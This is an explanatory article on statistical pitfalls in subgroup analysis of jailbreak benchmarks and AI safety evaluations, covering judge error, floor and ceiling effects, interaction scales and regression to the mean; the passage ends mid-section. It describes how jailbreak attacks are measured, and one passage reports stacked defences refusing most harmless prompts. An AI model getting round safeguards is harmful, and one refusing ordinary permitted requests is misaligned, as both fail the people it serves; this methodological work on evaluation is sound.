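# Statistical pitfalls in subgroup analysis of AI safety evaluations and jailbreak benchmarks

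## Items, trials and the claims made from subgroups

Subgroup analysis means estimating an effect separately in different parts of a sample, usually to find out whether a treatment works better for some than for others. Medical researchers divide patients by characteristics such as age or how ill they were at the start. AI safety evaluators divide test prompts. They give a language model a set of harmful requests, make a change such as adding a defence or switching to a new version of the model, and then repeat the requests. They then compare the results for the requests the model originally refused with the results for those it originally answered.

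A change that does nothing can still appear to affect the two groups differently, so a difference in the results doesn't by itself show that the change works differently on each. This can happen because a score at the bottom of its scale cannot fall, and because an evaluator who sorts prompts by a single result sorts them partly by luck.

### How a jailbreak benchmark works

Developers train most public language models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round that training, and a jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests and a procedure for counting how often a model complies. Each request is an item. A trial is one sampled response to an item under one condition, scored as a success or a failure. The intervention is whatever the evaluators change between conditions, such as an attack, a defence, a system prompt (standing instructions placed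 before the user's message), pressure from the user, or a new model version.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test by MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The test used 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy, and eight models whose weights anyone can download. Every model received the requests in plain form and again after they were rewritten using known jailbreak techniques.

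A judge then scores each response. The judge may be a person but is usually a classifier or another language model, because there are thousands of responses. An attack succeeds if the judge finds that the model gave the harmful help requested. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes, and interpreting it requires knowing whether it is a share of responses or of requests. Maple and colleagues use responses, while others use requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a request-level ASR rises when each request gets more attempts.

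It also depends on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the judges in common use embody different definitions of a successful jailbreak, so that apparent progress between studies can come from a change of judge. Even with the definition settled, judges make mistakes. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the ASR that a judge reports will on average be

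(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and a judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's responses. The judge overcounts harmful responses from one system and undercounts them from the other, so the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. When the MLCommons judge was checked against human labels, it had passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. Those rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, since a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses could hardly produce an overall ASR as low as the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues give. The judge's error rate must therefore vary with the kind of response, and an intervention that changes the style of responses may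 change the ASR without changing how many are harmful.

### A result is a draw from a probability

A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. An item therefore has a probability of success under a given condition, and a trial is one draw from that probability. If a request has a success probability of 0.15, the model will refuse it about 17 times in 20. An evaluator who asks it once will most likely record a refusal, which is accurate for that trial but doesn't show that the model sometimes answers the request.

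*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between runs. Larsen put 876 prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). A judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once. One request for a copyrighted passage brought ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Most prompts were far steadier, and for Llama 3.1 8B a single response agreed with the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. These figures may not apply to the largest systems. Some of the label changes also came from the judge. For one model, 154 prompts each produced identical responses at temperature zero, but the judge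 gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to a clinical trial result. When 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors use those percentages to estimate what would happen to other patients. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying probability, but the average can hide large differences between items. An ASR of 20% might come from a benchmark in which a fifth of the items always succeed and the rest never do, or from one in which every item succeeds one time in five. One trial per item would separate the items perfectly in the first benchmark, but any differences it showed in the second would be due to chance. Real benchmarks fall in between. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 100 harmful requests 49 times each under a range of settings, the ASR for single responses stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures.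 While that average stayed flat, higher temperatures lowered many items' probabilities and raised others above zero.

Evaluators sometimes repeat trials. When testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each of 98 multi-turn test cases ten times to allow for variability. But one trial per item is also common. The results table in AIMS's *HarmBench*, a Stanford compilation of responses to a well-known set of harmful requests, has 32,400 responses from 81 models to 400 items, which is one response per model for each item.

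### Baseline, headroom and saturation

An item's baseline is its success rate without the intervention. The intervention's effect on an item is the item's success rate with the intervention minus its baseline. The observed baseline can take almost any value between 0 and 1 if the item is run many times, but with one trial it is either 0 or 1, whatever the underlying probability of success. A baseline split divides items into subgroups by their observed baselines.

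Headroom is the distance from an item's baseline to the highest possible score, so an item with a baseline of 0.9 has headroom of 0.1. A saturated item has a baseline at or near the top, so even a strong intervention can barely raise its score. Which items are saturated depends on the direction of the scale. On an ASR, a request that the model always answers is saturated. Many safety reports instead count harmless responses, so their saturated items are the requests that the model always refuses. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.91% of single-turn harmful requests about child safety, which left its successors at most 0.09 percentage points to gain on that test. Opus 4.6 scored 99.95%.

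A saturated benchmark can contain many items that are not saturated, meaning that models could still score higher on them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level yet observed and differ by no more than measurement error. By that definition, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated.

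### Two meanings of interaction

For subgroup claims, the interaction effect that matters most is the amount by which one effect differs between groups of items. If a system prompt lowers the ASR by 5 points on requests about weapons and by 20 points on requests about fraud, the interaction effect is 15 points. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. They often reserve "interaction" for cases where two interventions together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the ASR is 40% with no defence, 30% with one defence alone and 25% with another alone. The separate reductions are 10 and 15 points, so without interaction the two defences together should lower the ASR by 25 points, to 15%. If it falls to 10%, the interaction accounts for the extra 5 points.

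*On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* (2009) shows that interaction and effect modification can each occur without the other. The two also call for different experiments. To estimate an interaction between two defences, evaluators must run both together, and the result can be far from what the separate results suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports such a test of seven jailbreak defences. When the defences were tested one at a time, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. When stacked, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single defence had refused, partly because some defences altered the text that others then acted on. A developer who had added up the separate measurements would have badly underestimated how often the stack would refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

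Both kinds of interaction depend on the scale of measurement. If an attack raises the ASR from 10% to 20% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another, the effects are equal in percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But the ASR doubles in the first group and rises by only a quarter in the second, so there is an interaction on the ratio scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that if the treatment and the grouping variable both influence the outcome, the effect will differ between groups on at least one of the two scales. Finding that an effect differs on some scale is therefore not very informative.

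### An invented study

In an imaginary study, a model receives each of 100 harmful requests twice, once alone and once after a fixed paragraph of text, which is the intervention. Each request gets one trial per condition. The model answers 30 requests in each condition, so the ASR is 30% in both.

The authors look further. They split the requests into those "refused at baseline" and those "answered at baseline", and tabulate what happened to each.

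| | Answered with the intervention | Refused with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at baseline | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Answered at baseline | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In the first group the ASR rises from 0% to 17%, and in the second it falls from 100% to 60%. The interaction effect is 57 percentage points, between five and six times its standard error by the usual formula, so it would pass a routine significance test. The paper reports that the unchanged average conceals two opposite effects. It proposes that the added paragraph weakens the refusal when the model was going to refuse, and makes the model more cautious when it was not.

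Published results can look rather like this. In the MLCommons data, harmful response rates under attack rose most for the two hazards with the lowest baselines, from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Sexual content had the highest baseline and was the only hazard to fall, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues propose that the hazards models refuse most often have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. They also caution that high-baseline hazards have less room to rise, but a 20% baseline could still rise by almost 80 points, and lack of room cannot by itself explain a fall. Their groups are more reliable than the invented ones in one respect, because they are subject categories and nobody assigned a request to "violent crimes" based on how a model had responded to it. However, the low baselines rest on very few harmful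 responses. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56% corresponds to three out of 192.

Developers and evaluators may act on subgroup results like these. A developer who believed the invented study would add the paragraph only to the kind of request that the model had answered, expecting to cut harmful answers there by 40 points. If the two effects are not real, the developer gains nothing and may leave out a defence that works. Subgroup results also influence which prompts stay in a benchmark. If evaluators treat every request that a model refused once as saturated on a safety scale and drop it, they will usually lose the request with a 0.15 chance of a harmful answer along with those that the model would never answer. When MLCommons screened about 12,000 candidate prompts, it avoided relying on one response by keeping only those to which at least two of twelve models had responded unsafely.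 Saturation also affects judgements about individual models. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds for harmful manipulation, and the company cited the test's apparent saturation when interpreting the score.

Readers should check three things before acting on the invented result. The first is whether arithmetic forced the sign of each change. It did, because every request in the first group began at 0 and every request in the second at 1, so each could change in only one direction. The second is whether chance alone could have produced changes of this size. Twelve requests crossed over each way, and those equal numbers should raise suspicion. The third, if neither explanation is enough, is whether the difference between the groups reveals anything about how the intervention works. Epidemiologists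 are wary of that inference. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for reporting medical research, warns that an interaction points to no particular biological mechanism, whether it is measured by differences or by ratios. The invented authors explain their result in terms of refusals and wariness, but a judge that misreads the longer exchanges could have produced the same table.

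## What floors and ceilings force

The baselines of 0 and 1 in the invented study came from single trials, so the true baselines may have been somewhere in between. Even if the evaluators had run each item thousands of times and knew every baseline exactly, the scores would still lie between 0 and 1, and those bounds alone would limit what a subgroup analysis can find.

### Limits on a single change

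If an item's success rate is b at baseline and p with the intervention, the change p − b must lie between −b and 1 − b. The rate therefore cannot fall if b is 0 or rise if b is 1.

These limits also apply to comparisons between groups. With baselines b₁ and b₂, the change in group 1 minus the change in group 2 must lie between (b₂ − b₁) − 1 and (b₂ − b₁) + 1. When the baselines are equal, that range is symmetric around zero, from −1 to 1. With baselines of 0.1 and 0.8, it runs from −0.3 to 1.7. With baselines of 0 and 1, it runs from 0 to 2, so group 1's change can never be lower than group 2's.

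A bound limits which way an item can move, but it doesn't make the item move. If the 70 refused requests in the invented study had baselines of 0 and the added paragraph had no effect, the model would have refused all 70 again. It answered 12, so either the paragraph had some effect or some of those baselines were above 0.

### Limits on a combination

The same limits apply when evaluators test two interventions, A and B, separately and together. The interaction effect is

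I = p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + b,

where p(AB) is the success rate with both. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), a guide for epidemiologists, uses this as its measure of interaction on the additive scale. It compares the combined rate with S = p(A) + p(B) − b, which is the rate that would result if the two separate changes simply added up. Since p(AB) lies between 0 and 1, I must lie between −S and 1 − S. So I must be negative whenever S exceeds 1, and positive whenever S is below 0.

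S exceeds 100% when the two separate gains add up to more than the headroom. Suppose one attack raises the ASR from 40% to 80% and another raises it from 40% to 75%. The gains are 40 and 35 points, the headroom is 60 points, and S is 40 + 40 + 35 = 115%. Even if the two attacks together succeeded every time, the interaction I would be −15 points. Any two attacks with these separate success rates would give a negative interaction, so the negative value is not evidence that they exploit the same weakness.

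Defences hit the floor instead, because the ASR can't fall below 0%. If each of two defences cuts the ASR from 30% to 10%, S is −10%, so I is at least +10 points even if the pair stops every attack. A perfect combination therefore looks disappointing if judged only by the sign of I.

### The same effect at different baselines

The sign of I can also mislead when the bounds don't force it. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are 0 at a success rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no floor or ceiling. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of every item, and together they add 4. On this scale, they don't interact and every item responds in the same way.

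| Baseline log-odds | Baseline rate | A alone | B alone | A and B | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +24 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% | −3 points |

An evaluator who split these items by headroom would find that A and B reinforce each other on items with low baselines and interfere with each other on the rest. The groups differ only in their baselines, so the split alone has reversed the sign of the interaction.

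The two signs have somewhat different causes. At a baseline of 50%, S is 126%, so the ceiling forces 26 of the 28 negative points. At 4.7%, S is 49%, so I could have been anything from −49 to +51 points. The sign there is positive because the curve that turns log-odds into rates is flat near the floor and steep in the middle. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a rate of 4.7% by 22 points and a rate of 26.9% by 46.

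### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists encountered this problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls further in the second condition. This doesn't establish that people forget faster there, because the share of correct answers is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, and the curve connecting the two is usually unknown. Loftus draws four possible rising curves. With two of them, the second condition still loses more information. With the third, the losses are equal, and with the fourth, the first condition loses more.

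An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling makes the effects equal. Such a rescaling stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps all scores in the same order. Attack success rate (ASR) has the same weakness as the share of correct answers if evaluators use it as an indirect measure of something else, such as how strongly a model is disposed to comply.

Only crossover interactions persist under every monotone rescaling, and they take two forms. In one, the intervention raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other, and rescaling can't turn a rise into a fall. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, give a medical example. Among women of normal weight, those who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who never had, while among obese women the ratio was 0.67. In the other form, the groups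 change order. If one group goes from 10% to 60% while another goes from 20% to 40%, the first group's range contains the second's, so its change is larger on any such scale. When both groups move in the same direction and keep their order, some rescaling will make the changes equal.

A quick check is to compare the interaction with the two main effects, which are the average effect of the intervention and the average difference between the groups. An interaction smaller than both cannot be a crossover. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue more generally that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable.

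With three or more levels of each factor, there can be an interaction that no rescaling removes, even without a crossover. Loftus gives an example with rows p, q and r and columns a, b and c. If the effects add up on some scale, each cell on that scale is the sum of a row value and a column value. The rate in cell rb (0.70) is higher than in qc (0.65), so r + b > q + c. The rate in qa (0.45) is higher than in pb (0.35), so q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives r + a > p + c. But the rate in ra (0.50) is lower than in pc (0.55), so no such scale exists. An evaluator with three groups of items and three strengths of attack could run the same test.

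Crossovers seem to be rare. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reports 66 significant interactions in two-by-two designs from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were clearly of the kind that no rescaling can remove. The researchers also showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised that an interaction was removable.

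Many of the published interactions were borderline cases, in which one factor seemed to have no effect at one level of the other. Such interactions would survive rescaling if that effect were exactly zero, but this is hard to establish. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn particularly against relying on a condition that is too hard or too easy, because small differences are very difficult to detect there. Requests that a model almost never answers are such a condition. An attack that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a baseline success rate of 0.01% to only 0.07%, so an evaluator who ran 300 trials would usually see no successes with or without the attack.

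No rescaling can remove the crossover in the invented study, but it is not very informative, because the split guaranteed a crossover once any items changed in both groups. A crossover is informative only when the items in each group could have changed in either direction. Loftus's argument also assumes that none of the true probabilities is 0 or 1.

### Interaction terms in logit models

Analysts often use a logit model for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up the contributions of different factors in log-odds and converts the total into a probability. To allow for an interaction between two factors, analysts include an extra term that applies only when both are present. Ai and Norton (2003) showed in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that the interaction effect on the probability can have the opposite sign from this term's coefficient, so reading the coefficient as the interaction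 effect can be misleading.

For two factors that are each present or absent, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the effect on the probability as

F(β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂ + c) − F(β₁ + c) − F(β₂ + c) + F(c).

F converts log-odds into a probability, β₁ and β₂ are the separate contributions, β₁₂ is the coefficient of the interaction term, and c stands for everything else. The expression is the same I as before. With β₁ and β₂ set to 2 and β₁₂ set to 0, I is +24 points when c is −3 and −28 points when c is 0, as in the table above. Ai and Norton reviewed 72 articles published in economics journals between 1980 and 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and found none that interpreted the coefficient correctly.

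Researchers still disagree about which number to report. Ai and Norton proposed calculating the effect on the probability for every observation and reporting the average. The economist William Greene objected that such an average can be close to meaningless, and the worked example supports his objection. A benchmark with half its items at 4.7% and half at 50% would have an average I of −2 points, which describes none of its items.

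A post on the research-methods blog Data Colada defends the coefficient for some purposes. It separates "mechanical" interactions, which come from the curve, from "conceptual" ones, in which one factor really changes the other's influence. The coefficient captures only the conceptual kind, so it suits questions about an underlying process, while the probability suits questions about outcomes. This distinction is useful, but it depends on the logistic curve being the right one. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) point out that researchers who interpret the coefficient are assuming a continuous hidden variable linked to the outcome by that curve, and that they rarely say so. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), asked about Ai and Norton's method, replied that no single summary of a nonlinear function is complete.

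### Dividing by headroom, and other repairs

An obvious fix is to divide each gain by the headroom, giving (p − b)/(1 − b). A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 20% to 60% then both count as half of what was possible. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the idea to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who proposed an equivalent formula in 1925 for measuring the effect of insect sprays. Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, argued for it in medicine in 1958. For example, she would measure the harm done by smoking as the share of people it killed among those who would have survived without it.

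Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, work out when this measure stays the same across groups with different baselines. For jailbreaks, this requires that an attack have a fixed chance g of overcoming any refusal, independent of whatever produced the baseline, and never turn a success into a refusal. Every group's success rate under attack is then p = b + (1 − b)g, where b is the group's baseline. An attack that adds a constant to the log-odds of success doesn't meet these conditions. Adding 2 closes 23% of the headroom from a baseline of 4.7% and 76% from a baseline of 50%, so an evaluator who normalised by headroom would report that the attack was about three times as effective on the second group.

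The measure is also awkward near the ceiling. The gain of 0.04 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 on child safety requests is 44% of the headroom. Drops are worse, because a drop from 95% to 90% counts as −100% and a drop from 95% to 0 as −1,900%. When an intervention lowered a risk, Sheps divided by the baseline instead. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend a measure that switches denominators like this, which keeps every value between −1 and 1.

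The relative risk is the new rate divided by the baseline. It would be constant across requests for a defence that blocks a fixed share of harmful responses. For attacks, assuming a constant relative risk soon leads to predicted rates above 100%. Attack A raises the ASR from 4.7% to 26.9%, a ratio of 5.7, and applying that ratio to a baseline of 50% gives 284%. The relative risk also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If the rate of harmful responses doubles from 10% to 20%, the rate of harmless responses falls by only a ninth, from 90% to 80%.

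Log-odds avoid both problems, but they are infinite at 0 and 1, so an item with one trial has no usable value. Calculating them from group averages can also make two groups appear to respond differently when they have the same baseline ASR and the same effect on every item. Suppose half the items in one group have baseline log-odds of −3 and half have 3, so the average rate is 50%. Adding 2 to every item's log-odds raises the average rate to 63%, and the log-odds of that average rise by only 0.54. If every item in the other group starts at 50%, the same change raises the average to 88%, and its log-odds rise by the full 2.

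Each repair uses its own model of "no interaction". The next table gives the combined rate that each model predicts from the separate results for A and B in the worked example.

| Scale on which A and B don't interact | Predicted from 4.7% | Predicted from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 49.0% | 126.2% |
| Relative risk | 152.5% | 155.2% |
| Gain divided by headroom | 43.9% | 97.2% |
| Log-odds | 73.1% | 98.2% |

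The actual combined rates were 73.1% and 98.2%. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is positive in the first group and negative in the second. It is negative in both groups on the relative risk scale, positive in both after dividing by headroom, and absent on the log-odds scale. Log-odds is the correct scale here only because the example assumed it. Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that, in real data, finding that effects add up after a logit transformation doesn't make other plausible scales less valid.

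They suggest trying several plausible scales to see whether the pattern holds. They also suggest matching the groups so that they start from the same score. If the baselines are equal, the group that ends up higher is the same on every increasing scale, and so is the group that changed more. But matching on measured baselines reintroduces chance error, since two items with the same measured score may have different true scores.

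### When percentage points are the right scale

Someone who only wants to know how many harmful answers will result can reasonably ignore most of this. *A Tutorial on Interaction* imagines a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The relative effect is larger in the first group, where the cure rate rises 2.5 times, compared with 2.25 times in the second. But a doctor with 100 doses should treat the second group, because that would cure five extra patients instead of three.

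The same applies to a defence that subtracts 2 from the log-odds of every harmful response. For every 1,000 requests, it prevents 381 harmful answers where the baseline is 50% and 41 where the baseline is 4.7%. A developer who can run it on only one kind of request should choose the kind with the 50% baseline, even though the two effects are equal in log-odds. Berrington de González and Cox also caution that accepting only crossovers as evidence of interaction would overlook important interactions.

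An effect measured in percentage points can't be assumed to carry over to other baselines. In Rohrer and Arslan's simulated example, a company offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting during a pandemic. Quitting falls from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. Mentoring on-site staff prevents far more resignations, 13.9 per hundred against 3.4, even though the effect on remote staff is larger both in log-odds and as a relative reduction. But if on-site staff were quitting mainly because of the pandemic, their baseline will drop when it ends, and mentoring remote workers may then prevent more resignations. A developer faces the same problem when a new model version has lower baselines than the old one. The figure of 381 harmful answers prevented per 1,000 requests was measured at the old baseline, and predicting the new figure requires an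 assumption about the scale on which the defence's effect stays constant.

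## What chance variation forces

Sampling alone could account for all 12 requests in the invented study that went from refused to answered. A request with a 0.2 chance of being answered will usually be placed in the refused group, but it will still be answered on the next trial one time in five, even if the intervention does nothing.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme first measurement to be less extreme on the next one. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, first in seeds and then in people. Bland and Altman point out in *Regression towards the mean* (1994) that parents and children in Galton's height data had the same average of 68.2 inches, but the children of unusually tall parents were, on average, closer to that height than their parents were. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, explains that the effect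 becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only a group chosen by its baseline. Both conditions apply when subgroups are defined by single baseline trials.

### The expected rate behind a score

When an item succeeds in k of n baseline trials, its expected success rate in the next trials depends partly on how true success rates vary across the benchmark. The Beta(a, b) distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a + b), is a convenient way to describe that variation. Most items' true rates lie near the mean if a and b are large, and near 0 or 1 if both are below 1.

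The height of the Beta curve at a true rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The chance of seeing k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives p^(a+k−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−k−1), which is another Beta curve, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is the item's expected true rate:

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The calculation treats every item as if it had arrived with a successes and b failures already on record. With m for the benchmark's mean, the same expression can be written as

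m + R × (k/n − m), where R = n/(n + a + b).

Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between items. An item's expected true rate lies a fraction R of the way from the benchmark's mean to the item's observed score. If the intervention does nothing, the item's score will on average move back toward the mean by the remaining 1 − R of that distance.

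Keats and Lord (1962), in *A Theoretical Distribution for Mental Test Scores*, derived these results for people answering test questions, so their n questions correspond to n trials of one item. They fitted the model to six sets of scores, and the curves looked close, although a significance test clearly rejected two. For one 60-question test, the model also predicted how 1,000 people's scores on one half would relate to their scores on the other half. This check is useful here because baseline and intervention trials are two halves of one test if the intervention has no effect.

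Some evaluators of language models now make the same binomial assumption. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) runs 40 trials for each model-item pair because a single trial could not distinguish chance variation from a real mismatch between the model and the item.

### An intervention that does nothing

In a hypothetical benchmark, the items' true success rates follow a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. The rates average 50%, with about a fifth below 10% and another fifth above 90%. The intervention changes none of them.

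| Baseline trials per item | Reliability | Share of items that failed every trial | Apparent change in those items | Apparent change in items that always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | +25 points | −25 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 31% | +12.5 points | −12.5 points |
| 10 | 0.91 | 18% | +4.5 points | −4.5 points |
| 40 | 0.98 | 9% | +1.2 points | −1.2 points |

With one trial per item, the procedure produces an average difference of 50 points between the two groups' changes. Running more trials per item reduces this error, but adding items only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

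The invented study fits this pattern. If true rates follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 0.93, the average is 30% and the reliability of one trial, R, is 0.43. An intervention with no effect should then appear to raise the refused group to 17% and lower the answered group to 60%, as in the table. The 57-point interaction effect equals 1 − R, or 0.57.

An item with true rate p has probability p(1 − p) of failing and then succeeding, and the same probability of succeeding and then failing. An intervention with no effect should therefore produce about as many crossings in one direction as in the other, whether or not the true rates follow a Beta distribution. The invented results give no reason to think that the added paragraph did anything, though they don't prove that it did nothing.

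On most safety benchmarks the average ASR is well below 50%, so the apparent change is larger for requests answered at baseline than for those refused. For example, if success probabilities across requests follow a Beta(0.05, 0.95) distribution, the average ASR is 5%. When requests are grouped by a single baseline trial and rerun, the ASR will appear to rise by only 2.5 points in the refused group and fall by 47.5 points in the answered group. If a team adds a useless defence and reruns only the requests that got through, the defence will appear to stop almost half of them.

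*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found that, in one set of real logs, cases with baselines of at least 80% fell by 16.1 points on the trials used to select them but by only 0.5 points on held-out trials.

### Change contains the baseline

Some analysts correlate each item's change with its baseline instead of dividing the items into groups. *The relationship between baseline value and its change* (2005) describes both methods in dental research, where lesions are the items and investigators group them by a threshold. Correlation has its own problem, mathematical coupling, because the change is calculated from the baseline.

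Let x be the baseline score and y the later score, with equal variances V and correlation r. The covariance of x with y − x is rV − V, or −(1 − r)V. The variance of y − x is 2(1 − r)V. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives

correlation of change with baseline = −√((1 − r)/2).

If x and y are unrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between x and the change, y − x, is −0.71. It is −0.50 when the correlation between x and y, r, is 0.5, and −0.22 when r is 0.9. It disappears only when r is 1, where an intervention with no effect leaves every score the same and the correlation is undefined.

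Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that many trials of blood pressure drugs reported larger falls in patients who started with higher blood pressure. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the association disappeared when apparently appropriate methods were used.

Testing whether the correlation differs from 0 is therefore useless, but the right value to test against is not obvious. Some biologists have shuffled the later scores among their subjects, which amounts to testing against −0.71. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, object that shuffling assumes the two measurements are unrelated. Only a very powerful treatment would make them so. If an intervention does nothing and each condition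 gets the same number of trials, r should equal the reliability. In the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark, the value to test against is then −0.50 with one trial per condition and −0.21 with ten.

### Oldham's remedy

P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962 that researchers plot change against the average of the two measurements, (x + y)/2, instead of against x. The covariance of y − x with that average is

(Var(y) − Var(x))/2.

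The shared terms cancel, so the correlation is 0 whenever the two sets of scores are equally spread out. An intervention with no effect doesn't change the spread, so the false association disappears. If high-baseline items really gain less than low-baseline ones, the scores tend to move closer together and the correlation is negative.

Oldham's method has limits even in medicine. Chiolero and colleagues point out that it relates change to the average of the two measurements, while most researchers want to know how change relates to the baseline. A developer needs the baseline relationship too, because they have to decide which requests to protect before seeing any later results. Fontanari and Santos add that the spread grows whenever subjects respond differently for reasons unrelated to their baseline. In their blood pressure example, random differences in response would raise the variance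 by 37%, and Oldham's plot would slope upwards even though the average response was the same at every baseline.

Bounded scores can also change the gaps between items. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, defend a rule that most stroke patients regain about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics had attributed the evidence for the rule partly to coupling. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that patients' scores become less spread out during recovery, which coupling can't explain. They concede that a ceiling on the scale could also narrow the spread. An attack that adds 2 to every item's log-odds can narrow the spread in this way without any noise. Two items with baselines of 50% and 95.3% go to 88.1% and 99.3%, and the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 11. With baselines of 4.7%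 and 50%, the same attack widens the gap from 45 points to 61. Oldham's plot would slope downwards in the first benchmark and upwards in the second.

With one trial per condition, the plot contains almost no information. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance depends only on the average, so an ASR of 30% gives a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 regardless of which items succeeded. Oldham's correlation then shows only whether the intervention moved the overall ASR towards 50% or away from it. The method also requires equal numbers of trials in the two conditions. In the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark, ten baseline trials and one intervention trial would give a correlation of +0.38 even if the intervention did nothing.

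### Using the reliability directly

Analysts can also keep the ordinary plot of change against baseline and calculate the slope that noise alone would produce. Fontanari and Santos show that this slope is R − 1, where R is the reliability of the measurement. For blood pressure, R is about 0.69, so the slope is −0.31. They simulated 100 patients and obtained a slope of −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.29. Someone testing that slope against 0 would have concluded that the drug worked differently at different baselines, but the interval includes −0.31, so the data are compatible with no such difference.

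Whether an effect looks real or could be noise can depend entirely on the reliability of the measurements. In data on how 30 lizards' heat tolerance changed after exposure to heat, the slope was −0.87. Fontanari and Santos calculate that noise could explain this slope if the reliability was 0.585 or lower, and that a reliability like that of blood pressure would point to a real effect. Two measurements per lizard aren't enough to tell which was the case. An evaluator with one trial per condition has the same problem, but one with several trials can estimate the reliability from how well the trials agree.

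Evaluators who know the reliability, R, can also correct the slope. Blomqvist's method computes (slope + 1 − R)/R, which turns the noise-only slope of R − 1 into 0. In simulations of 500 children by Chiolero and colleagues, it recovered the true slope on average when the value used for R was accurate. Fontanari and Santos agree that it is unbiased in principle, but with 100 subjects the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one and was sometimes further from the truth. They are more critical of a popular correction that uses no information about noise, because it can create false effects and hide real ones. They prefer to test the uncorrected slope against R − 1, which seems sensible for benchmarks of a few hundred items. Blomqvist's correction becomes more attractive as the number of items grows.

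### The split chooses the sign of an interaction

Regression to the mean also affects tests of two interventions, where the interaction effect is I = p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + b. Suppose neither A nor B has any effect, alone or together, and each item in the Beta(1/2, 1/2) benchmark gets one trial in each of the four conditions.

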